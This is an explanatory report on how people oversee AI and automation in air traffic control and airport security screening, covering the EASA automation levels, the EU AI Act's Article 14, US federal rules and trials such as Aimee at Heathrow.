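# Human Oversight of AI in Air Traffic Control and Airport Security Screening

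## How aircraft are directed and passengers screened, and where AI enters

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, on the ground and in the air, while keeping traffic moving. Airport security screeners search passengers and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items before boarding. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs screening at most airports. Other countries divide the work differently, but the stages are much the same. In both fields, trained people follow written rules and use software that predicts, warns or recognises. How much control they have over the outcome depends a good deal on where in the work the software is used.

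### One flight, from flight plan to landing

An airline flying from Philadelphia to Chicago files a flight plan with a route, an altitude and a departure time. The first people to affect the flight are usually traffic managers, who balance demand and capacity across airports and airspace but do not separate individual aircraft. Their main tools are ground stops, ground delay programmes and reroutes, according to *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from the American pilots' association AOPA. If storms reduce the number of landings Chicago can handle, holding aircraft at the gate in Philadelphia is better than having them circle over Illinois.

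At this stage, software predicts how many aircraft will reach each piece of airspace and raises an alert where the number looks too high. Traffic managers decide how to respond. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, each facility's traffic managers may adjust flows inside their own area, but the national Command Center has final approval of any measure that crosses from one facility to another. SMART, the FAA's AI system for planning traffic flow, also belongs to this stage. After the managers' decision, the Chicago flight may be assigned a runway time. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures*, it is expected to leave within five minutes either side of that time.

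The flight now needs a clearance. SKYbrary's *ATC Clearance* gives the international definition of a clearance as an authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under conditions specified by an air traffic control unit. A flight receives several, covering taxi, take-off, departure, en-route, approach and landing. Each comes from a controller, the licensed person who keeps aircraft apart in a given area by issuing clearances and instructions.

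In Philadelphia, the first clearance comes from the clearance delivery position in the tower. Much of this step is already automatic. The route clearance arrives on a screen from the regional en-route center, and the controller adds local departure details and sends it by data link. The older of two such services does not require the crew to acknowledge receipt, according to the FAA, but the newer one requires a response from the cockpit. A separate ramp tower directs aircraft near the gates. FAA ground control then passes the aircraft to tower control at the runway, according to the airport's *How are Flights Directed?* The tower controller may first tell the crew to line up and wait on the runway, which does not permit take-off. Take-off clearance is a separate decision, and the controller must first judge that there is enough spacing.

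After takeoff, departure control handles the flight, using radar to keep departing aircraft separated. The flight then climbs into the airspace of an en-route center, where each team manages one block of airspace, called a sector. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an edition since replaced, says a team usually has a radar controller, who talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart, and a radar associate, who plans ahead, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and watches a tool that predicts conflicts. Near Chicago, an approach controller takes over the flight and fits it into the line of arrivals. The tower controller there clears it to land.

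Separation is the minimum distance that all these controllers must keep between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a British training course in which the minimum is 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* gives 3 miles for aircraft at the same altitude within 40 miles of the radar antenna and 5 miles beyond that, with exceptions in both directions. Instructors also teach trainees to issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed, because a radio can fail or a pilot can be slow to turn.

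Controllers can amend a clearance whenever they think it necessary to avoid a conflict, and the latest clearance replaces the earlier one. Pilots should read back altitudes, headings and runways so that both sides can catch a misheard number. A pilot can refuse a clearance and ask for another.

Meanwhile, software compares the radar tracks. If two aircraft seem about to lose separation, it raises a conflict alert, which calls for the radar controller's immediate attention but proposes no solution. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for the British air traffic service NATS, say the same of controllers' tools in general, which identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. In the cockpit, by contrast, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues an advisory, an order to climb or descend, directly to the pilot. A pilot who departs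 from a clearance to follow an advisory tells the controller as soon as possible afterwards.

The supervisor of the unit normally issues none of these clearances. Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, the person supervising the watch, who can be a manager, a supervisor or a designated controller-in-charge, assigns people to positions, monitors traffic volume and equipment, listens in on frequencies when workload permits and makes corrections on the spot. The FAA wants the role staffed separately as far as possible, but a controller who stands a watch alone also takes on the supervisory duties, and nobody else in the room checks that controller's work.

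### One passenger, from booking to the gate

Screening of passengers on the same flight begins before they leave home. The airline collects each passenger's name and date of birth at booking and sends them to TSA, which compares them with government watchlists in a process called prescreening. The software produces a match or no match, and the result can determine whether the airline may print a boarding pass and whether the passenger faces extra checks at the airport.

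At the checkpoint, an officer checks that the identity document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. A camera may help by comparing the passenger's live face with the photograph on the document. The output is again a similarity score, which counts as a match if it is above a set threshold. These systems are spreading. In *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, Liang (2026) reported in September on new TSA e-gates and on facial verification by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). At a typical e-gate, a match opens the barrier, and the officer deals mainly with the people it does not let through.

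Next, the passenger goes through a body scanner, which usually shows officers a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger. Its software marks a spot on the outline, and a screener (the officer who examines images, bags or passengers at a checkpoint) pats down that part of the body. The carry-on bag goes through an X-ray machine, where software may draw a box around a suspicious object. Both marks are alarms. The screener then does alarm resolution, which means deciding whether the alarm marks a real threat by looking again, opening the bag, swabbing it or searching the person. If there is no threat, the passenger walks on to the gate, where airline staff check the boarding pass. Checked bags go through similar machines out of the passenger's sight.

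The checkpoint supervisor has a wider job than the supervisor of a control room. In a job announcement for Yakutat, Alaska, TSA lists scheduling and rotating officers, responsibility for equipment, and incident reports for the police. It also expects the supervisor to screen passengers personally and make independent security decisions. Roughly, the screener decides whether an alarm has a harmless explanation. If the screener cannot find one, the supervisor decides whether to search further, call an explosives specialist, call the police or stop the lane. The same announcement requires good colour vision for the automated screens and forbids filters that enhance it, so the agency clearly still expects its staff to look at the images themselves.

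### Rules, optimisation and machine learning

Much of the software in these two workflows is called AI but is rules-based, meaning it follows instructions that people wrote and has not learned from data. Controllers also follow rules, some of which could be programmed in a few lines of code. For example, under the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, they serve aircraft on a first come, first served basis, except that an aircraft in distress goes ahead of all others and air ambulances get priority.

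An optimiser is given a goal and some limits, such as minimising total delay while keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, and searches possible plans for the best one. A machine-learning program learns to recognise a pistol on an X-ray by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of labelled images, without anyone writing down what a pistol looks like.

The difference affects how a person can check the output. The checker can read a rule to see why it fired, and can test an optimiser's plan against the limits it must meet, even if the plan looks odd. A learned classifier usually gives no readable reason, so the checker has to rely on its measured error rates and a second look at the object.

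Carvell and colleagues ran a rare side-by-side test of the first two methods, putting two prototype programs through three simulated half-hour exercises from the NATS course for new controllers. Instructors graded the results. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon is an optimiser that keeps adjusting each aircraft's waypoints and levels. In January 2025 both failed most categories, but Hawk scored higher on controlling technique because its solutions looked like ones that instructors teach, whereas Falcon tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones. After revisions, Hawk passed three of the four categories in August 2025 but still failed on safety. The assessors found that neither program had lost separation, but both had left situations in which separation was not guaranteed.

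Two prototypes with three runs each are too few to show which method is better. The safety result is more informative, because both programs would have received perfect scores on a simple count of collisions and near misses. Carvell and colleagues mention machine learning only as a subject of research in this kind of control, and they describe any automation of controllers' decisions as still distant.

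Learned systems are closer to use on the airport surface. NATS has tested one such system, Aimee, at Heathrow, and Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* also reports tests at Singapore Changi. Aimee analyses live camera images and transcripts of pilots' radio calls. It flags possible conflicts and leaves the decision to the controller, although the article raises the possibility that Aimee might someday make the decision itself. For ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, engineers had a computer work out in advance which advisory is best in each of a vast number of possible encounters. The article describes ACAS X as informed by AI, but its core is better described as optimisation.

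| Stage | What the software produces | Usual method | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic planning | Prediction of excess demand | Calculated flight paths, fixed limits | Traffic manager |
| Radar control | Conflict alert | Calculated flight paths, fixed limits | Controller |
| Cockpit | Advisory to climb or descend | Rules in TCAS, optimisation in ACAS X | Pilot |
| Airport surface (trials) | Alarm from camera images | Machine learning | Controller |
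| Prescreening | Match with a watchlist | Mostly rules for comparing names and dates | TSA staff |
| Identity check | Match between two faces | Machine learning | Screener |
| Body scan and baggage X-ray | Alarm on a place or object | Rules, increasingly machine learning | Screener |

### False alarms, misses and base rates

All of these systems make mistakes. A false alarm is a flag on something harmless, as when a baggage scanner marks a block of cheese because it is about as dense as some explosives. A miss is a failure to flag something dangerous, such as a knife that lies edge-on to the X-ray beam and shows up as a thin line. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything or everyone screened. If 10 bags in 100,000 contain a weapon, the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

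When weapons are rare, most alarms can be false even if the scanner is fairly accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100,000 bags contain weapons, and that a scanner catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless bags. It will raise about 5,000 false alarms, so a screener who opens every flagged bag will find a weapon about once in 556 searches. It takes some discipline to search a bag properly after several hundred harmless ones.

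Controllers and pilots also have to deal with false alarms. A conflict alert can go off because the software assumes both aircraft will stay on their current paths, even though the controller has already told one of them to level off. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is safe but tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they now do more often than when engineers designed it in the 1980s. Designers can reduce alarms in any such system by raising the alarm threshold, but with the same sensors and software, the system will then miss more real dangers.

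### Seconds in the air, rights at the checkpoint

Air traffic control and security screening differ most in what a person can do after software gives a warning or fails to give one. A controller can hold an aircraft at the gate but cannot stop one in flight, so waiting half a minute is also a decision, and the controller may have less time than that. Scientific American reported that warnings appeared on controllers' screens at least 20 seconds before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. An en-route controller with a predicted conflict often has minutes, which is enough time to get a second opinion from a colleague but not for much discussion. The FAA tells pilots that controllers cannot take time from their duties to explain an instruction as it happens, but pilots can write or telephone later to ask for the reasons.

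A screener can stop the belt, keep the bag, scan it again and fetch the supervisor, and the delay normally does nothing worse than make someone miss a flight. But the screener acts on a person, who has rights to privacy and equal treatment, and the search may involve that person's body. TSA's vacancy notice *Lead Transportation Security Officer* says that officers must pat down passengers of their own gender because of those privacy interests, and that the agency hires with this in mind. The passenger also has less power than a pilot, who can refuse a clearance and still expect another one, whereas a passenger who refuses to be searched does not fly. A false alarm in the air usually leads to a needless turn or takes a few seconds of a controller's attention, while one at the airport affects a single traveller, and it can happen again on the next trip if the cause is a name that resembles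 one on a watchlist.

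## What human oversight means, and what the rules require

Human oversight usually means that people can correct the software they work with, as a controller can when it issues a conflict alert and a screener can when it draws a box on an X-ray image. This ability is easy to overstate, because a person can be formally responsible for a system's output without any realistic way to notice or stop a mistake. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts Europe's aviation safety rules, made the same point to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, writing that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026).

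### The definition and its conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an acceptable level. People must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer and less severe. The definition came from a 2025 seminar in Germany for computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, which may be why it covers the organisation as well as the person at the screen.

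They call oversight "deliberate" when an organisation gives someone the job and trains them for it. A colleague who happens to spot an error is useful, but the organisation can't count on that happening again. Oversight can also be distributed. An operator might watch individual outputs while a specialist handles borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that the operators and developers are talking to each other.

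To monitor a system, the overseer must get the relevant information in time, notice it among everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. A screener may miss a threat because the X-ray angle hides it, because the next bag is already coming up, or because it looks like a phone charger. A better scanner would help with the hidden object, but the other two mistakes need a slower belt or more training.

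To intervene, an overseer needs permission to act, the skill to do it, a correct picture of what is happening and some willingness to risk being wrong. There must also be an action that would work in the time left without unacceptable harm or disruption. For example, a checkpoint supervisor may have the power to close a lane if a scanner seems unreliable, but closing it is very disruptive when the queue is long and several flights are boarding.

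Gaube and colleagues set out three aims for oversight, ranked from least to most demanding. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the system still appears to work, and the person has to find its wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy means overriding the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, ideally so that the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

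The ranking fits a desk job better than a radar position. A controller who takes over a full sector from software has to work out where every aircraft is, what clearance each one holds and which pairs are converging, all while the traffic keeps moving. Gaube and colleagues do add that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation. Synergy is especially hard at the checkpoint, where people can add errors as well as remove them. After hundreds of false alarms, a screener could easily dismiss a correct one.

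### Oversight away from the screen

Some errors show up only across many cases. If a face-matching camera wrongly rejected one group of travellers twice as often as another, an officer at the gate could not tell from any single rejection, and someone would have to add up the results for each group to find the difference.

For this reason, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means watching the work as it happens, with the power to stop, change or override a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight usually relies on totals collected over days or weeks, and leads people to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or to change how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. A controller who rejects a bad recommendation is exercising real-time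 oversight, and by reporting it also gives engineers information they can use to improve the system.

The people in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and checking the results. They can also pass a problem on. For example, a controller cannot retrain a prediction program but can report a problem with it to the people who can.

### The controller's options

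Air traffic control is one of four examples that Gaube and colleagues examine in detail. The AI in their example predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, projects each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends conflict-free paths. Most controllers today do not have tools that make such recommendations. The AI can fail because of bad input data or a wrong prediction. It can also solve one conflict and create another, or recommend something unsuitable because it lacks information that the controller has.

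Controllers monitor this system partly through its own alerts and predicted paths. They also keep a background awareness of anything odd, such as an unexpected weather warning, and compare the software's picture with flight strips, instruments and reports from ground staff. A controller who doubts a recommendation considers how reliable the system has been lately, how confident they are in their own judgement and how busy they are. The controller can then do one of six things:

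- accept the recommendation as it stands;
- override it and use their own solution;
- modify it, for instance by adjusting one of its parameters;
- ask someone else to verify it, such as the pilot, the supervisor or ground staff;
- disable a function for a time, if the risk is high, and go back to manual procedures;
- call technical support or log the problem for later analysis.

These options protect different aircraft. Overriding a bad recommendation helps the two aircraft on converging paths. Disabling a faulty function helps every aircraft in the sector, but the controller has to do the function's work by hand from then on. Logging the fault helps only later flights. If a warning comes late, there may not be time to ask someone to verify a recommendation.

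Gaube and colleagues are not quite clear about who may switch a function off. In one passage, both controllers and supervisors may do so, while in another, switching systems on and off is the supervisor's decision. A real control room would have to settle this beforehand, because there would be no time to argue about it during a malfunction.

Co-authors with knowledge of the field wrote the example by filling in a template, and it contains no measurements of how often controllers catch errors. The oversight it describes also may not be "deliberate". Gaube and colleagues count every decision to accept or override a suggestion during ordinary control work as oversight. But a controller's main job is to keep aircraft apart, and on a busy afternoon nobody may be thinking about whether the software is sound. The paper does list heavy workload and an unclear division of duties between controller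 and supervisor as ways oversight could fail. Its hiring example carries a similar risk, because the two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other.

Away from the radar screen, engineers record the intermediate steps of each prediction, such as the wind estimate and the aircraft's assumed performance, so they can trace why a prediction was wrong. Experienced controllers look for errors that recur across sectors. Developers study which recommendations their colleagues accepted or rejected, and retrain the software. Compliance staff can demand evidence and approve or suspend a system. Many organisations also run a change in simulation for several weeks without an incident before using it.

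Many organisations have a basic fallback system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely if the main system becomes unusable. Gaube and colleagues add that overseeing the controllers themselves is harder at such times, so different procedures apply.

### Authority and accountability

Final authority is the power to make the decision that takes effect, and a person can have it without overseeing anything. A pilot, for example, may refuse a clearance but cannot see the software that helped produce it. Conversely, a safety engineer who studies rejected recommendations can get the software changed but has no say over individual clearances. Accountability is separate from both and means having to answer for the outcome.

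EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, defines authority as the ability of either the AI-based system or its end user, such as a pilot or controller, to make decisions without needing the other's approval. Level 1 software assists people, and Level 2 software also acts under their oversight. At both levels, EASA regards the accountability of the people involved as unchanged from current practice. That includes Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority, so a controller could be fully accountable for decisions that software partly made.

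This arrangement is reasonable only if the controller can step in. Otherwise, the organisation has made someone responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can then become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations. EASA accepts that Level 3, where software has full authority to make and carry out decisions, will require new thinking about accountability. Its September 2026 paper still listed "who remains responsible" as a question for regulators to raise with applicants.

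### EASA's levels and SESAR's roles

EASA's full scale describes what the software does and how much authority the user keeps. In the 2024 concept paper, the scale begins at Level 1. The 2026 paper adds Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct user or link to any decision.

SESAR JU, the European partnership that develops new air traffic technology, describes a similar progression from the controller's side in its *Automation roadmap*, which names four roles. An enhanced decision-maker makes every decision, using an overview of the feasible options. A director receives one optimal solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say. A supervisor decides which aircraft or situations the automation will handle, and can override it. A safeguarder watches over a system that otherwise runs by itself. SESAR's supervisor is a working controller, not the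 person who runs a watch in an American facility.

The table matches the roles to EASA's levels by their descriptions, and the fit is only approximate.

| EASA level | What the software does | User's authority | Closest SESAR role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user | Not specified | None |
| 1A, augmentation | Helps a user gather or analyse information | Full | None |
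| 1B, assistance | Helps a user choose between actions | Full | Enhanced decision-maker, director |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Supervisor |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial | Supervisor |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with an override after an alert | Limited | Safeguarder |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None |

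Software moves from 1A to 1B when it helps the user make a choice as well as providing information, even if the choice is only whether to accept one suggested radio frequency. At 2A, the software also carries out actions, but the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. EASA's example is an automatic landing in which the software decides to continue but the pilot can still break off the approach.

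Level 2B lets the software make some decisions with relative independence and divide tasks with the user as the situation changes, but the user must still be able to intervene in every action. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks in ordinary language with the single human pilot. At 3A, the user can override the software only when safety or security requires it, as when one operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends a flight after an alert. Level 3B has no user who can override the software.

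SESAR JU numbers its roles 1 to 4, so its level 2 differs from EASA's. It expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 by 2030, at level 2 by 2035 and, in certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045. If that timetable holds, controllers will make the final decision on individual solutions into the mid-2030s, but by 2045 some controllers will be safeguarders for part of the flight.

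The safeguarder has the weakest position of the four, because the override depends on a warning. In SESAR's version, the system detects that it may be leaving the conditions it was designed for and suggests a return to a lower level. If it fails to detect this, the controller may never learn that there was anything to override. SESAR JU also expects controllers' competence to depend on operating the system efficiently instead of on knowing specific sectors, which would let them cover wider areas. Yet Gaube and colleagues count on knowledge of local airspace, among other things, to help controllers recognise a bad recommendation. A controller with much less of that knowledge would probably be a weaker safeguard.

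An EASA level describes the division of work, not the quality of the software, so a low level does not mean that a system is safe. The agency also sets limits that apply regardless of human oversight. Under the 2024 paper, it would initially refuse machine learning in the two most demanding of its four classes of air traffic software, even if people had labelled all the training data. Programs that learn without labels could be used only in the least demanding class. The model must also stay fixed after approval, so that controllers work with the same software they learned to judge in training.

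### Four systems on the scale

EASA gives a system the highest level any of its functions reaches, and that level does not change during operation. It tells applicants to look at the whole task instead of dividing the system into small functions, and to assume the higher level when in doubt. The scale is for aviation safety, so applying it to security equipment is an analogy, though a useful one.

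An ordinary conflict alert has no level in the 2024 paper because EASA classifies only systems that contain machine learning. The alert calculates conflicts from radar tracks and fixed limits. A version trained on data would be Level 1A, because it would only supply information.

A traffic-flow program that recommends a ground delay or a reroute is Level 1B if the traffic manager chooses the measure and carries it out. If the software sends out the new departure times itself once the manager agrees, it is Level 2A. The manager makes the same decision in both cases, but at Level 2A has less opportunity to notice a mistake before the decision takes effect.

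Baggage detectors are harder to classify. Software that draws a box around an object and leaves everything else to the screener is Level 1A. If it also diverts the bag to a search table automatically, it resembles Level 2A, since the screener can still release the bag. If the machine sends every bag that doesn't trigger an alarm straight to the aircraft, and nobody looks at those images, it both makes and carries out the decision to clear them. For those bags it is close to Level 3, and under EASA's rule the whole machine would get that level, even though the screener still has authority over the flagged bags.

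A face-matching gate also acts by itself when it opens the barrier. If an officer watches each traveller and can stop anyone, Level 2A is a fair description. The usual arrangement, in which the officer deals mainly with rejected travellers, is closer to Level 3A. That officer can easily correct a false rejection because the traveller asks for help. An impostor who is falsely matched has no reason to complain, so nothing alerts the officer to the error.

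### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

Europe's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the most explicit legal description of an overseer's abilities. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

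- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
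- intervene in its operation or stop it, through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirements on understanding, automation bias and interpretation correspond to what Gaube and colleagues call monitoring, and the powers to override and stop correspond to intervention. EASA's concept paper expands on interpretation, calling for explanations at the right level of detail and at the right moment, and distinguishes between what users and developers need. A controller might need a few words on why the software recommends a turn, whereas a developer investigating the same recommendation might want to see the model's inner workings.

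In air traffic control, the required stop procedure is safe only if the controller can carry on with a fallback, because aircraft keep flying when the software stops. Even if an organisation can show that an override button exists and that staff have had a course on automation bias, its overseers may still miss most of the system's errors. Gaube and colleagues point out that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

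### How far the Act reaches into aviation

Article 14 affects most aviation equipment only indirectly. Under Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, only a few provisions, not including Article 14, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. Section B includes the regulation on civil aviation security, which covers screening equipment. It also includes EASA's founding law, the Basic Regulation, but only where it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment.

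The Act affects aviation by amending those other laws. Article 102 amends the aviation security regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts detailed measures on the approval and use of security equipment. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation to require the same for AI that serves as a safety component, in future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. These requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 14.

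A duty to "take into account" is weaker than a duty to comply. The Commission and EASA can adapt the five abilities to a control room, and a controller has no right under the Act to demand a stop button. This makes sense to some extent, because aviation already has its own approval system, and two sets of certificates for the same software could conflict. However, the AI Act alone does not specify what oversight a new air traffic tool must have. Biometric systems and passenger data come under separate provisions.

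The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due in phases. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For aviation products under Section B, however, the relevant date is when the aviation rules themselves change.

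### EASA's proposals

EASA is now drafting those changes. It began preparing before the Act became law, and designed its concept papers to be compatible with the high-risk requirements, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The terms of reference for the new rules, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and changes to the rules of each field. The regulations to be amended include those on controller licensing, air traffic services, ground equipment and aerodromes.

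On 10 November 2025, the agency published the first part as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA intends it to support AI in the fields that Article 108 names and to make later use in other fields easier. The consultation ran for three months. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to carry the general framework into the regulations for each field. The agency's September 2026 paper lists the first notice among its recent work and does not mention a second.

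Levels 1 and 2 do not cover the cases in which a person has least control. EASA addressed these in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says that the draft extends to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from logic or written knowledge. The earlier paper did not cover rules-based systems, so the new draft comes closer to covering the kind of software that controllers mostly use.

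Neither the notice nor the concept paper is binding law, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. The agency also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on a tool. It told the Asia-Pacific regulators that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Because this gives organisations a reason to say that a person checks everything, regulators have reason to find out whether that person examines the output or simply approves it.

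### The American rules

The United States has no general AI law like the European one. The FAA is unusual in that it both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), written mainly from its position as a regulator, is a plan for how it might approve AI in aircraft and their operation, and imposes no duties. The FAA wants to work within the existing approval system, introduce AI in small steps and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service.

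In the roadmap, the FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because that can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming", although it adds that software only represents a situation and is not aware of it. The wording could matter after an accident, because people may find it easier to blame a "team member" than a tool that somebody chose to install.

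The main rules for AI that federal agencies use themselves are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. They apply to the FAA as the operator of air traffic control and to TSA at the checkpoint. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact when a person is involved in the process.

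The agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems. They must test a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. They must provide suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable, and seek feedback from users and the public. Where appropriate, they must also offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Article 14 has no equivalent to this last requirement, as it concerns the overseer's abilities rather than the rights of those affected.

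Whether a system meets the definition of high-impact depends partly on how people use it. A face match that determines whether a traveller may pass, or a baggage alarm that leads directly to a search, is a strong candidate. A system that recommends traffic-flow measures is a less clear case. If managers compare its recommendations with their own forecasts and often change them, the recommendations are one input among several. If managers accept nearly all of them, the system's output has arguably become the principal basis for their decisions, even though their formal authority is the same. The agency has to judge how its own staff use the system. Its chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system, with a written explanation, if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

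## Who has the final say over an aircraft's clearance

In a radar sector, the controller issues the clearances, and no AI system in service does so. Carvell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no existing system automates a controller's decisions. American policy is to keep it that way, at least for now. Asked whether AI would take over managing the airspace, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "hell no" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, April 2026).

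The controller does not always have the final say over what an aircraft does. A pilot can deviate from a clearance in an emergency, and an order from the cockpit's collision-avoidance system overrides the controller's. Regulators made this rule explicit only after a 2002 collision killed 71 people.

### From conflict to clearance

Suppose two airliners 80 nautical miles apart are flying towards each other at the same altitude, each covering 8 miles a minute. They will lose the 5-mile separation in a little under five minutes. In that time the controller has to detect the conflict, choose a solution, transmit it, check the pilot's readback and watch the aircraft comply.

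Controllers normally detect conflicts early by comparing routes and levels on the radar screen and the flight strips, with help from tools that project each aircraft's path. The conflict alert is meant for conflicts that the controller has missed or not yet solved, and it typically comes no more than two minutes before the predicted loss of separation.

The controller could climb one aircraft by 1,000 feet, which takes about 40 seconds at a typical rate once the climb has begun, or turn one or both aircraft. The choice depends on the other traffic and on what the controller has already agreed with colleagues. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers at work, describes how the controllers of adjoining sectors agree the heading and level at which an aircraft will cross between them. Failing to deliver the aircraft as agreed counts as bad controlling, so a solution that looks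 fine on one controller's radar screen can still be a poor one.

Most tools give little help with this choice. Controllers at Maastricht, for example, can select two flights and see when and how closely they would pass on their current tracks, but must work out for themselves what to do. Researchers are testing tools that go further. Unmanned Airspace reported a European trial in which eight controllers worked with a digital assistant for resolving conflicts.

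The controller then transmits the decision by voice or data link. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) summarises the international rules for voice messages. Besides clearances, the controller can give instructions, which direct the pilot to take a specific action, such as turning left. The pilot reads back the safety-related parts, and the controller listens for discrepancies and corrects them. This catches a misheard altitude only if the controller is listening closely, which is harder when other pilots are waiting to speak.

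A data-link message avoids mishearing, but the pilot can still dial the wrong altitude into the autopilot. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes a planned check that compares the cleared altitude with the one the aircraft reports its crew has selected. The ground system could then find the mistake before the aircraft flies through the wrong level.

| Step | What the controller does | What tools usually do today |
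|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares routes and levels | Project flight paths and mark possible conflicts |
| Solve | Chooses a turn, level or speed, and agrees changes with the next sector | Show how close two aircraft will pass |
| Transmit | Speaks the clearance or sends it by data link | Carry the message |
| Read back | Listens and corrects | Display the pilot's reply, if sent by data link |
| Monitor | Watches the aircraft comply | Track it, and raise a conflict alert if danger remains |

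Two of the best-known European projects would change different rows of this table. Aimee, at Heathrow, helps a controller check whether a runway is free. ARGOS, at Maastricht, would choose solutions and, for some flights, also transmit them.

### Aimee at Heathrow

Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres tall, so its top can be in low cloud while the runways below are clear. Controllers then have to use radar to tell whether an arriving aircraft has left the runway, and they leave extra time between landings. When NATS announced the Aimee trial, it said this reduced landing capacity by 20%, and it hoped to recover all of that capacity.

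Aimee's supplier, Searidge Technologies, trained its neural network on archived video to identify aircraft in images from cameras around the airfield. When an aircraft has completely left the runway and its safety strip, the controller gets an on-screen alert and decides whether to clear the next aircraft to land. According to Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures* (2020), pilots would receive the same communications with or without the system.

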